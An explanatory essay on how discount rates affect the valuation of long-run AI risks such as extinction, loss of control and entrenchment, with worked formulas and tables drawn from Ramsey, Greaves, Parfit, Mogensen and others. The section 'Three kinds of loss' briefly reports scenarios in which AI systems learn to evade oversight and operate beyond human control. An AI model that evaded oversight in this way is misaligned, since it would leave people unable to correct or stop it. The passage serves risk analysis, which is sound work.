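# Discounting and long-run AI risk: how much future losses count in policy decisions today

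## What does a discount rate do to a distant loss?

Discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it falls. Governments discount when they compare a policy's costs, most of which come early, with benefits that may take decades to arrive. The discount rate, which sets how much weight is lost each year, can determine whether a flood barrier or a cut in carbon emissions looks worth the money. Policies meant to make artificial intelligence safer raise the same problem in an extreme form, because their main benefit may be avoiding a disaster that would last for centuries or forever, such as human extinction. Discounting could remove nearly all of that benefit, depending on which rate applies, what it applies to, and when the harm begins.

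Take a loss of $1 billion, in today's prices, that is certain to happen at some later date. This is what it counts for in a decision today:

| Discount rate on consumption | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $905 million | $607 million | $368 million | $6.7 million |
| 3% | $741 million | $223 million | $50 million | $306 |
| 7% | $497 million | $30 million | $912,000 | less than a ten-thousandth of a cent |

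Each entry is a present value, which is what a future cost or benefit is worth today after discounting. The entries use exponential discounting, which takes the same percentage off the remaining value for each year of delay. At a constant rate r, a loss t years away keeps a fraction e^(-rt) of its value. (Compounding annually instead of continuously gives higher figures, for example $1.15 million instead of $912,000.) The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, calls this fraction the discount factor and defines it as the amount society could give up today in exchange for one unit at the later date and be indifferent to the trade. So a government that discounts at 7 percent would pay up to $912,000 now to prevent the billion-dollar loss in a century.

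A loss halves in weight every 69 years at a discount rate of 1 percent, and every ten years at 7 percent. Small differences in the rate therefore have large effects over long periods. Greaves attributes almost all of the disagreement between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over climate spending to their discount rates, which were 1.4 percent for Stern and 5 percent for Nordhaus. A loss a century away weighs about 37 times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician whose 1928 paper on saving is the starting point for most of this theory, once wrote that the world will eventually cool and everything will die, but that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing". Beard and Kaczmarek quote the passage in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, partly because Ramsey's 1928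 paper condemned discounting welfare.

### Where the rate comes from

One way to choose a discount rate is to use the return on other investments. At 5 percent a year, compounded continuously, $6.7 million grows to $1 billion in a century, so spending more than $6.7 million now to prevent a billion-dollar loss a century away seems worse than investing the money and giving the proceeds to the victims. Greaves points out that this argument compares the policy with another investment, not with spending the money on ourselves now. The two comparisons give the same answer only if society is already saving the right amount. The argument also fails for human extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate.

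The other way starts from people's welfare and leads to the Ramsey rule. It assumes that the value of the future is the sum of everyone's welfare in each year, with some weight on each year. The welfare a person gets from consumption c is written u(c), where c includes everything from rice to clean air, as far as it can be priced. Three things can reduce the good that one extra unit of consumption does in year t, compared with one extra unit today.

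The first is pure time preference, ρ, which gives welfare less weight only because it comes later. It multiplies the value of the extra unit by e^(-ρt). Whether ρ should be above zero is an old ethical dispute.

The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year of a catastrophe that ends the stream of benefits. The probability that anyone is still there in year t to enjoy the extra unit is e^(-ht). *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the general point that the hazard rate enters a sum of expected welfare exactly as a discount rate on welfare would. Here h covers only the background risk. Beard and Kaczmarek stress that the part of the risk that a policy changes belongs among the policy's costs and benefits, not in the rate.

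The last part of the discount rate comes from growth. If consumption per person grows at the rate g, people in year t are richer, and an extra unit of consumption does less for a rich person than for a poor one. When consumption rises by 1 percent, the value of an extra unit falls by about η percent. With growth of 2 percent, consumption doubles in roughly 35 years, and an extra dollar then does half as much good as it does today if η is 1, or a quarter as much if η is 2. Over t years, growth multiplies the value of an extra unit by e^(-ηgt).

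Multiplying the three factors gives e^(-(ρ + h + ηg)t), and so the yearly discount rate on consumption is

r = ρ + h + ηg.

Many authors, including Greaves, combine ρ and h into a single symbol, which leaves the rule with two terms. This causes confusion, because ρ is a moral judgement and h is an estimate about the world. Stern's figure of 0.1 percent for the combined term is all hazard, as Greaves notes, but it is often mistaken for a small time preference. The British government's formula keeps a separate term for hazard, as the consultancy Oxera explained in *A formula for success* (2020).

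With Stern's values of ρ = 0, h = 0.1 percent, η = 1 and g = 1.3 percent, r is 1.4 percent. Over a century, the hazard alone would leave 90 percent of a loss's weight and growth alone would leave 27 percent, so together they leave about 25 percent. Growth accounts for nearly all of the reduction. Nordhaus used a ρ of 3 percent and an η of 1 in 1994. If we assume growth of 2 percent, those values give a rate of 5 percent. Over the same century, time preference alone would leave 5 percent of the weight and growth alone would leave 14 percent, so together they leave 0.7 percent. Stern's values therefore give the loss 37 times as much weight. The difference in growth rates accounts for a factor of two, and the rest comes from replacing Stern's 0.1 percent hazard with 3 percent pure time preference.

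### Welfare and consumption

The rule contains two discount rates. The rate on welfare is ρ + h, and the rate on consumption is the full r, which adds the growth term. Stern's rates are 0.1 percent on welfare and 1.4 percent on consumption. Someone who thinks future people matter exactly as much as we do can consistently discount future consumption at 3 percent (if η is 1.5 and growth is 2 percent), because future people will be richer and an extra dollar will be of less use to them.

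Many people who argue about discounting haven't noticed that they are talking about different rates. *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics* (J. Paul Kelleher, 2017) defines the rate of pure time preference as the weight on utility, or welfare, at different times. Greaves uses the example of a headache. If the sufferer's psychology and circumstances are held fixed, someone who rejects time preference will say that a cure is worth the same in any year. The growth term in the discount rate gives no reason to disagree, since economic growth doesn't make a headache hurt less.

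The confusion matters when a policy saves lives. Analysts often put a money figure on a death avoided, called the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people will pay for a small cut in the risk of death, scaled up to one death. If that figure is $10 million today, discounting it over a century at Stern's 1.4 percent gives a present value of $2.5 million. But richer people will pay more for safety. If the figure rises in step with consumption, it reaches about $37 million after a century, and the present value is $9 million. The second calculation removes the growth discount, which is right if the loss of a life is as bad in a rich century as in a poor one. Greaves warns of the same mistake with environmental goods, where analysts take today's price for something that will be scarcer or more precious later and discount it at the rate for ordinary consumption. She recommends starting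 with the future price and discounting that instead.

The Ramsey rule also values only small changes to a future that otherwise goes ahead as expected. Greaves makes this point about global climate policy. Tyler Cowen, in *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?*, argues that the growth term suits only very small changes in individual wealth, which most questions about later generations do not involve. Christian Tarsney, in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, goes further and calls discount rates over long horizons "at best a poor proxy" for the considerations behind them.

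The growth term in the discount rate depends on people being richer at the later date, and after an extinction there are no people. Extinction is a very large change, so it should be valued the way Greaves describes for large changes, by comparing the total value of the future with and without the disaster. The loss is then whole years of welfare, which are discounted at ρ + h. Growth, if anything, makes this loss bigger, because the lives that never happen would have been better.

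### Three kinds of loss

Unlike extinction, the other two losses leave people alive, at least for a time, so they need separate treatment.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that shape important outcomes. Bengio (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey to which over 100 experts contributed, considers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. These may arise if the systems learn to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, according to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed definitions of loss of control for the safety organisation Apollo Research and found disagreement over whether people could ever regain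 control, which matters for discounting because it affects how long the harm lasts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible, while an earlier edition of Bengio's report defined it by the absence of any clear path to recovery.

Stix and colleagues placed published scenarios on two scales, severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it would be to interrupt the harm). Their mildest category, "deviation", covers trouble that is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and their example is human extinction. It is clearer to treat extinction separately and keep "loss of control" for outcomes people survive, though loss of control can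 lead to extinction.

Entrenchment is a distribution of power, resources or values that has become very hard to reverse. It leaves people alive, possibly in large numbers and in some comfort. It can happen without any malfunction, since AI systems could do exactly what a small group of owners want. The founder of Formation Research, in *Here Are The Pathways*, uses "lock-in" for a feature of the world that stays stable for centuries or longer, but admits that the definition is a bit vague. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that extinction is not the only event whose effects we could predict to last that long. His summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, lists other candidates, including a global concentration of power, institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence, the settlement of space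 and the first immortal beings. MacAskill is not very confident that any of this will happen, but thinks it likely enough to be worth steering.

All three losses could count as existential risks, a term that covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A loss of control that people reverse after ten years would not count, because it isn't permanent.

### Onset and duration

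The table at the start dealt with a loss that happens once. The losses that matter here continue over time, so they have both an onset (how long until the harm begins) and a duration (how long it lasts). People tend to call a risk "long-term" without saying which they mean. The cooling of the world that Ramsey wrote about has a remote onset. MacAskill's events could begin within our lifetimes and last more or less indefinitely. In November 2025, Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that the threat of losing control would grow significantly within a couple of years.

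Suppose that a harm costs one unit a year, starts in year T and never ends. Its present value is the sum of e^(-rt) over every moment from T onwards, and that sum is

e^(-rT) / r.

The two parts of the formula do different jobs. The top, e^(-rT), is the markdown for the wait. The bottom handles duration: 1/r is the number of years' worth of harm that a permanent loss amounts to on the day it starts, which is 100 years at 1 percent and 20 years at 5 percent. With two onsets and two rates the results, in units of one year's loss, are:

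| Discount rate on consumption | Harm begins in year 10 | Harm begins in year 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.5 | 13.5 |
| 5% | 12.1 | 0.0009 |

Raising the discount rate from 1 to 5 percent divides the present value of the harm that begins in year 200 by about 15,000, almost entirely because of the 200-year wait. At 5 percent, this harm counts for almost nothing. The same increase divides the present value of the harm that begins in year 10 by 7.5. The ten-year wait accounts for a factor of only 1.5, and the remaining factor of five comes from discounting the later years of the harm more heavily.

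A high discount rate makes the permanence of an early harm almost irrelevant. At 5 percent, 92 percent of the discounted value lies in the first 50 years of the harm, so an analyst who used that rate would care only slightly more about a disaster that lasted forever than about one that ended after half a century. That is a serious distortion if we most want to avoid the part that can't be undone. But 12.1 years' worth of harm is still a lot. If the yearly loss were a tenth of the world's present consumption, the total would be 1.2 times what the world consumes in a year, and a policy that lowered the chance of it by one percentage point would be worth about 1.2 percent of a year's consumption.

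The formula assumes a constant yearly loss, but people under an entrenched order might lose a fixed share of a growing economy. The loss then grows at the rate g, and r − g replaces r in the formula. When η is 1, r − g equals ρ + h, the discount rate on welfare. On the Nordhaus numbers from earlier, that rate is 3 percent, and the harm beginning in year 10 rises from 12 years' worth to 25. On Stern's numbers it is 0.1 percent, and the same harm rises from 62 years' worth to 990, nine-tenths of it from beyond the harm's first century. (If ρ and h are both zero, the sum has no finite value, which is one of the standing difficulties with treating all generations alike.) Much of the difference between a large answer and an enormous one therefore comes from ρ and h, neither of which depends on how rich our descendants will be.

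If present decisions do leave out long-run AI risks, the cause may be ρ, h, ηg, or an estimate that puts the onset too far in the future. Or the discount rate may have little to do with it, and the risk may be excluded earlier because officials think it too improbable or because nobody has put a value on it.

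## Should welfare count for less because it comes later?

Nearly all philosophers who have written about pure time preference think ρ should be zero. Economists are more divided. Some treat a positive ρ as a fact about how people save and spend, and others defend it on moral grounds.

### The case for zero

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He refused to discount later enjoyments, calling the practice "ethically indefensible" and attributing it to a weak imagination. His gloomier remark about the cooling world came from an earlier after-dinner talk to a private Cambridge society. The economist Ken-Ichi Akao thinks the talk and the paper are consistent, because Ramsey was expressing a personal discount rate in the talk and discussing a public one in the paper (as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes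 to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, 2023).

Ramsey gave a verdict and hardly any argument. Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit supplied the argument in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), which can be set out in three premises:

1. A given amount of welfare is equally good whoever has it.
2. The date at which someone lives doesn't, by itself, change what their welfare is worth.
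3. Anything else that usually goes with a later date, such as doubt about whether a benefit will arrive, can enter the calculation under its own name.

If all three hold, there is nothing left for ρ to represent.

The second premise is the hardest to deny. Being born later doesn't make people less deserving or their needs less pressing. Cowen and Parfit compare distance in time with distance in space. Someone who shoots into a far-off wood and wounds a stranger can't plead that the stranger was far away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, applied discounting to the past in the blog post *Against Discount Rates* (2008). At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, saving the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600 would have justified burning more than 1.2 billion people in 2008. This is a good argument against a 5 percent rate but a weaker one against low rates, since at 0.5 percent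 Bruno would count for about eight people.

Parfit did the most to establish the third premise. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, he asked how much weight we should give to remote harms such as deaths from escaped radiation. Forecasts of such deaths are often wrong, so he proposes multiplying each harm by its probability. A positive ρ would also discount deaths we could predict with certainty. Forecasts also don't get worse by a fixed percentage each year. Physicists, for example, know quite well how long buried waste will stay dangerous.

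Opportunity cost is a separate matter, and it applies only to things people can invest, not to a year's enjoyment of the countryside or a year of being alive. The Ramsey rule already accounts for growing wealth through the term ηg. Parfit adds that some people in a rich century will still be poor, and that it would be wrong to discount their welfare because their neighbours are rich. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that those neighbours will be better placed to help than we are. That is a reasonable reply about poverty, but it doesn't apply to extinction or to an order that nobody can change, because later people couldn't reverse either one.

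That leaves the first premise, impartiality, and the best moral defences of a positive ρ reject it.

### Favouring the generations close to us

Most people think that parents may favour their own children over strangers. Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’*, extends this to whole generations. (The phrase is Stern's, and δ is another name for ρ.) The next generation are our children and the one after that our grandchildren, with the tie weakening at each step. Caring more about our children doesn't imply that anyone else has a lower moral status, any more than loving a spouse does.

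One difficulty is that each of us is related to only a few of the people who will be alive in 2150. Mogensen therefore asks what the present generation should do as a group about problems that need international action, including risks from AI. As a group, the present generation is related to everyone in the future, since they will all descend from somebody alive now.

Parfit objected that kinship can't support an ordinary discount rate. We owe something to everyone and more to our kin, so as kinship weakens, our concern for our descendants should fall only to the level we owe a stranger. Mogensen accepts this limit and shows that a constant rate soon violates it. At 1.5 percent a year, one person now outweighs 1,710 people in 500 years, so we would also have to value one of our own people above 1,710 strangers alive today, which Mogensen finds excessive.

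Suppose partiality leads us to give our own generation a weight of 1 and a stranger a weight of 0.1, and the extra 0.9 halves with every 30-year generation. Our children's generation would then have a weight of 0.55, the same as under a constant discount rate of about 2 percent a year.

| Years from now | Weight under partiality | Yearly fall since the previous generation | Weight at a constant 2% |
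|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.55 | 2.0% | 0.55 |
| 90 | 0.21 | 1.4% | 0.17 |
| 150 | 0.13 | 0.7% | 0.05 |
| 300 | 0.10 | 0.03% | 0.003 |

So partiality does not yield a constant yearly rate. The rate starts at 2 percent and falls almost to zero after 300 years, by which time partiality gives welfare 40 times the weight that a constant rate would. An official could appeal to our children and grandchildren to defend a constant ρ, but that argument does not apply to the distant generations whose welfare a constant ρ discounts most heavily.

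A falling rate also creates a problem, which Ramsey saw in 1928. With the figures above, we are almost indifferent between a benefit in year 300 and the same benefit in year 330. But the people alive in year 300 will value the earlier benefit 1.8 times as much as the later one, so they may undo our plans. Ramsey assumed that successive generations share the same preferences, and concluded that the rate must be constant. Mogensen replies that only a single mind has to be consistent, and that different generations have different children to care about.

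Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the bolder view that nearness in time strengthens our duties even without kinship. Lloyd imagines someone trapped in a bunker who can stop one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 in 70 years. Many of the people Lloyd asked would stop the first. That choice needs a ρ of only about 0.26 percent, so it gives little support to the rates economists use, and it doesn't show how people would weigh harms centuries away.

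Lloyd explains the intuition by saying that people who live at about the same time can influence many of the same events, and so share a moral burden. It's unclear why sharing this burden should make someone's death matter more. Lloyd doesn't have a full account of which relationships create special duties, and presents the idea as a way to shift the burden of proof. But like Mogensen, Lloyd thinks that the weight must level off above zero, since no delay could make one death today worse than a billion deaths later.

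The level of that floor determines how much partiality matters for extinction. Lloyd compares two uses of $3,500. Given to the Against Malaria Foundation, it saves about one life soon. Spent on reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology, at $7 for each extra life, it adds 500 lives in expectation, nearly all of them in the remote future. The malaria donation is therefore the better use of the money if the floor is clearly below 1/500. Lloyd finds such a floor reasonably plausible, whereas Mogensen thinks the weight should never drop below 1/500. Both rely mostly on intuition for the number. The $7 figure is even less secure, because it comes from the bottom of a range of $0.10 to $100 per year of life. At the top of the range, the same money adds half a life, and the malaria donation is better even without any time preference.

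Partiality may also be the wrong principle for harms that we cause. Parfit held that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm on people. Mogensen disagrees, because killing one's own child seems worse than killing a stranger. Even so, most of us would hesitate to say that a company may endanger strangers more freely than friends. If AI developers create a risk, the relevant duty may be not to impose it. Mogensen also thinks morality permits far more partiality than it requires. We may have to favour our children over remote descendants somewhat, but much less than we are allowed to.

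### Would a zero rate demand too much saving?

Capital earns a return, so a sacrifice now can produce larger benefits later. If later welfare counts in full and very many people will live in the future, the present generation may have to give up most of what it has.

Ramsey found this in the original model. It assumes that there is a maximum possible level of welfare, which Ramsey called "Bliss". The optimal rule is

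saving × value of an extra unit of consumption = Bliss − present welfare.

John Maynard Keynes gave Ramsey a simple explanation of the rule. If a nation that saves z pounds a year saves one pound less, it delays its approach to Bliss by 1/z of a year. The welfare lost is 1/z times the gap between Bliss and present welfare, and at the optimum this loss equals the gain from spending the pound. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300. Spending the other £200 gives it a welfare level of 3, which is 5 units below Bliss. Spending one more pound would add 1/60 of a unit, and 300 times 1/60 equals the gap of 5. Ramsey admitted that nobody would normally suggest saving so much.

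The economist Kenneth Arrow made this into a leading objection to a zero rate. Arrow calculated that with ρ at zero the optimal saving rate would be at least two-thirds, and called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". A special case in Ramsey's paper shows where such figures come from. If capital earns a constant return i and η is also constant, the share of capital income to save is

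(i − ρ) / (ηi).

When ρ is zero, the optimal share of income to save is 1/η, whatever the return. An η of 1.5 gives Arrow's two-thirds. With the same η and a return of 5 percent, raising ρ to 1.5 percent lowers the share to 47 percent, and raising it to 3 percent lowers the share to 27 percent.

But doubling η to 3 while leaving ρ at zero lowers the share to 33 percent, so time preference isn't the only way to reduce it. New inventions can also reduce it, since they make later people richer without any saving on our part, though Ramsey noted that they can raise it by creating new wants that saving would help to satisfy. The choice between raising η and raising ρ matters a good deal for extinction, because a higher ρ discounts our descendants' lives, while a higher η only makes extra consumption less valuable to those who are rich.

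Cowen and Parfit reply more directly that if the trouble is excessive sacrifice, we should say that no generation has to give up more than some fair amount. Discounting would make future deaths count for less even when we could prevent them with almost no sacrifice. Arrow's position is similar. He assumed that each generation recognises a duty to treat all generations equally but won't sacrifice itself completely. When every generation saves on those terms, and expects its successors to do the same, the outcome is the same as if everyone had discounted the future exponentially. That explains why moderately selfish generations behave as though ρ were positive, but it gives no reason to think that later welfare is worth less. A limit on total sacrifice is also unlikely to rule out a safety policy that costs a fraction of a percent of income.

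### Infinite futures

A more technical objection is that equal treatment is impossible if the future never ends. Suppose the welfare of successive generations is 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on forever. If we raise the first generation's welfare from 0 to 1, the new future is better for one generation and worse for none, so it should rank higher. But both futures contain infinitely many generations at each level, so we could turn the old one into the new one just by reordering it. If order doesn't matter, the two must be equally good, which contradicts that ranking.

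One could avoid this problem by allowing reorderings of only finitely many generations at a time, but not if the ranking must also be continuous. Continuity means that if one future is strictly better than another, a small enough change to everyone's welfare can't reverse the ranking. Peter Diamond showed in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965) that no complete ranking of infinite futures can be continuous, treat finite reorderings as equally good and always favour a future that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Tjalling Koopmans had reached a related result in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960). He assumed, among other things, that if two futures begin with the same period, we can delete that period and bring everything else forward without changing which is better. Any continuous ranking that meets his conditions must sometimes prefer to have the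 better period first.

These are theorems, so we can avoid their conclusions only by rejecting a condition. Continuity looks like the easiest one to give up. Ramsey avoided infinite totals by adding up shortfalls from Bliss, a sum that can be finite even when total welfare isn't. Later economists ranked one future above another if its running total of welfare eventually pulls ahead and stays ahead. This method ranks survival above extinction, provided life is worth living, but it leaves some pairs of futures unranked and doesn't determine how much we should pay to survive.

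The theorems give almost no support to the values of ρ in use. They don't apply to a future that must end, and a ρ of a millionth of a percent would satisfy Koopmans's theorem as well as 3 percent would. Any constant background risk of extinction also makes expected total welfare finite, even if ρ is zero, as long as yearly welfare stays bounded.

### Prescribing a rate or reading it from markets

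Cowen and Parfit separate the question of whether it is right to care less about later people from the question of whether a government should overrule a majority that does. Democracy bears only on the second. Citizens might fairly ask why moral philosophers should set ρ at all, and if most people care less about later welfare, perhaps their government should too. That principle doesn't help a voter decide what to support, however, and the people with the most at stake can't vote yet.

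It is also unclear what most people want. Lloyd reviews a 2003 survey of the public by the psychologist Shane Frederick. When asked to compare a death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, 64 percent of respondents called them equally bad. But the median respondent thought that a programme would have to save 324 lives 100 years from now to match one that saves 100 lives this year, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2 percent. In another question, 54 percent chose saving 100 people now and 50 in 25 years over saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years, although the second option saves ten more people. Frederick suspected that merely offering such a choice suggests to respondents that future lives count for less. Some respondents may also have doubted that the later lives would really be saved. We can conclude only that many people discount a little in some settings and not at all in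 others.

Stern and Nordhaus disagree partly about whether to base ρ on ethics or on the returns that people accept in markets. Arrow (1996), in *Intertemporal equity, discounting, and economic efficiency*, calls the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive, and the prescriptive approach usually leads to a low or zero ρ. Stern took the prescriptive approach and discounted future welfare only for the risk of extinction. Nordhaus looked for values that would reproduce observed returns, and by 2007 had moved from a ρ of 3 percent to 1.5 percent. Nordhaus also complained that Stern's ethics came from British utilitarianism and its "baggage". Mogensen answers that John Rawls, perhaps the most prominent critic of utilitarianism, also rejected pure time preference.

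The descriptive method has trouble isolating ρ. Suppose capital earns 5.5 percent and consumption grows at 2 percent. Then ρ and h must add up to 1.5 percent if η is 2, or 3.5 percent if η is 1. Both versions fit the market equally well. The choice between them matters a great deal for extinction, which removes whole years of welfare, but hardly at all for an ordinary investment, because both give the same discount rate on consumption.

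Nordhaus treated η as a measure of aversion to inequality between generations, and Stern and Taylor replied that a high value fits badly with economists' views on inequality today. At an η of 3, an extra dollar does 125 times as much good for someone with a fifth of another person's income, so transferring money from the richer person to the poorer one would be worthwhile even if more than 99 percent of it were lost. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that η should describe how much good consumption does, and that concern for equality belongs in ρ instead. That would change what ρ means and would also discount the lives of rich descendants, which their wealth alone doesn't seem to justify.

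Market interest rates also reflect the wrong preferences. A person who borrows at 6 percent to buy a car is weighing their own present against their own future, and people who don't yet exist have no say in that choice. Lloyd cites a survey by the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews in which respondents who were more impatient about their own affairs were, if anything, less inclined to discount the later benefits of public policy. If that result is robust, private saving is a poor guide to what citizens want for later generations. Market returns are still the right guide to what else the money could earn. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, treat that question as the basis of one of the two main approaches to social discounting.

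In surveys, experts agree more on the overall discount rate than on its parts. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje, 2018) collected answers from 197 people who had published on discounting, most of them economists. Their median discount rate on consumption was 2 percent. For ρ, the median was 0.5 percent, the mean was 1.1 percent, and the most common answer was zero. The same researchers later surveyed philosophers, whose median rate on consumption was also 2 percent (*Philosophers and Economists Agree on Climate Policy Paths but for Different Reasons*, 2023).

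Agreement on a 2 percent discount rate is reassuring for climate policy, but less so for extinction. Two experts could both recommend 2 percent even if one sets ρ at zero and the other at 1 percent, because the growth term can make up the difference. If both use Stern's 0.1 percent hazard, the first would value preventing an extinction in 20 years about 13 times as highly as the second.

### An extinction in 20 years and an entrenchment in 200

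The table uses the formula for a permanent harm to show the full range. It applies the discount rate on welfare, with h at 0.1 percent and ρ as shown, and assumes the harm removes the same amount of welfare each year. Entries are in years' worth of that loss. The last two rows use the partial weights described earlier, one with a floor of 1/10 and the other with a floor of 1/500.

| Weight on later welfare | Extinction in year 20 | Entrenchment beginning in year 200 |
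|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 980 | 819 |
| ρ = 0.5% | 148 | 50 |
| ρ = 1.5% | 45 | 2.5 |
| ρ = 3% | 17 | 0.07 |
| Partiality, floor of 1/10 | 121 | 82 |
| Partiality, floor of 1/500 | 28 | 2.0 |

Raising ρ from zero to 3 percent divides the value of preventing the extinction by 56 and the value of preventing the entrenchment by about 12,500. Under partiality with a floor of a tenth, by contrast, the entrenchment keeps two-thirds of the weight of the extinction, year for year, because nearly all the weight in both cases comes from people so remote that they count as strangers. Lowering the floor to 1/500 gives results close to those for a constant rate between 1.5 and 3 percent.

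An entrenched order would presumably destroy less welfare than extinction. If it destroyed a tenth of each year's welfare, lowering its chance by one percentage point would be worth about ten months of the world's welfare at a ρ of zero, 22 hours at 1.5 percent and 34 minutes at 3 percent. Lowering the chance of extinction in year 20 by the same amount would be worth nearly ten years of the world's welfare at a ρ of zero and two months at 3 percent, before adding anything separately for the people who would be killed.

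## Does a risk of extinction justify discounting the future?

Someone who sets ρ at zero still has a reason to discount future welfare, because there may be nobody alive to enjoy it. They can give each year's welfare its full weight and multiply it by the probability that people are still alive that year, which doesn't treat any generation as less important.

Suppose total welfare is a constant u a year for as long as humanity lasts, and the hazard rate is always h. Discounting each year's welfare at ρ + h and adding up all the years gives a future worth

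u / (ρ + h).

When ρ is zero, this equals u/h, which is yearly welfare multiplied by the expected number of years humanity will survive. At Stern's hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, the expected survival time is 1,000 years.

Stern's figure amounts to a 9.5 percent chance of extinction per century. Rendall (2024) calculates in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that it also implies a 99.3 percent chance of extinction within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which is roughly how long people have farmed. Rendall finds the figure for one century plausible but the other two much too pessimistic. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high.

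Even so, a risk of this size justifies very little discounting over the periods that most policies cover. To justify a 3 percent discount rate on welfare by extinction risk alone, we would have to believe that humanity has a 95 percent chance of dying out within a century, which hardly anyone does. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the median estimate at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks was a 19 percent chance of extinction by the same date. Spread evenly over the years, each estimate comes to about 0.23 percent a year. At that rate, a loss 20 years away keeps more than 95 percent of its weight.

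Ord's figure also covers outcomes that people survive, and those don't belong in h. As Rendall points out, a nuclear war that killed most people would probably leave some alive, and what we do now could still affect their descendants. Entrenchment doesn't belong in h either. An analyst who added its yearly chance would be treating everyone who lived under the entrenched order as if they didn't exist.

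### The paradox of doom

If the discount rate includes h, a higher risk of extinction raises the rate and makes distant benefits count for less today. Most of the benefits of preventing extinction are distant. Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude in *The Paradox of Doom* that acknowledging the risk weakens the incentive to reduce it.

Their model treats individual death and human extinction as separate risks. In each period, humanity goes extinct with probability h. If it survives, each person dies with probability m, whatever their age, and new people are born at rate b. People in the model have no other reason to discount.

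A purely selfish person gives next period's welfare a weight of (1 − h)(1 − m) relative to this period's. The two risks are interchangeable, since the person is equally dead either way. Someone who cares about a whole family line counts the descendants' welfare too, and the weight becomes

(1 − h)(1 − m)(1 + b).

When births exactly replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1 and only 1 − h remains. A birth can make up for a death because the child enjoys the consumption that the parent missed, but it can't make up for an extinction, which kills the child as well. A planner who adds up the welfare of everyone ever born ends up with the same weight in the long run.

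With a life expectancy of 80 years, the individual risk of death, m, is about 1.25 percent a year. If the extinction risk, h, rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, a selfish person's discount rate goes from 1.35 to 2.25 percent, while the rate for an altruist who cares equally about all their descendants goes from 0.1 to 1 percent. The altruist's rate is thus multiplied by 10, and the selfish person's by about 1.7. Growiec and Prettner also work out an intermediate case, in which the discount rate depends on the survival of a gene's copies. A child carries only about half of a parent's genome, so births offset only part of the individual risk.

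The derivation is sound, and its implication holds for most investments. A flood barrier that will be needed in a century keeps 90 percent of its value at an annual extinction hazard of 0.1 percent and 37 percent at a hazard of 1 percent, and a planner who learned that the higher figure was correct should build fewer barriers. The hazard also affects how we rank AI risks against each other. An institution that would prevent an entrenchment in year 200 keeps 82 percent of its value at the lower hazard but only 14 percent at the higher one, because humanity may well be gone by then.

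Preventing extinction is different because it changes the extinction risk, h, and the model contains no policy that does so. The paradox comes from the discount rate alone. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for cases where people believe that a given intervention will lower the risk. But anyone proposing a safety policy claims that it will lower the risk, so the exception covers nearly every case of interest.

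The paradox also does not easily explain why governments do so little at present, which is one thing Growiec and Prettner want it to explain. They observe that political decisions are made as if h were about zero. If so, h isn't making anyone impatient yet, and the neglect must have some other cause.

### What it is worth to lower the risk

Whether a higher h weakens the case for prevention depends on what the policy does to the risk. Take first a policy that removes a single danger, such as the release of one unsafe AI system, and so raises the chance of surviving this year by Δ. If people survive, they go on to face the usual hazard h. The policy is worth Δ times the value of the future:

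Δu / (ρ + h).

The policy's value falls as h rises, as Growiec and Prettner would expect. At a higher hazard, humanity is likely to die out sooner from another cause even if the policy works, so the policy gains less time. If ρ is zero and Δ is one percentage point, the policy is worth ten years of the world's welfare at a hazard of 0.1 percent and one year at a hazard of 1 percent.

Now take a policy that lowers the hazard in every year by the same proportion, for example a lasting inspection regime that stops one dangerous project in a hundred. For small cuts, its value per unit of proportion is

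hu / (ρ + h)².

The h on top is there because a given proportion of a large risk is a bigger reduction than the same proportion of a small one. The bottom is squared because the hazard counts against the policy twice. It shortens the future that each year's protection preserves, and it makes us less likely to reach the later years of protection at all. The value rises with h until h equals ρ, and falls after that. With ρ at 1 percent, the two policies compare as follows, in months of the world's welfare:

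| Hazard rate (h) | One-off cut of one percentage point | Lasting cut of 1% of the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.5% | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 2% | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 1.7 |

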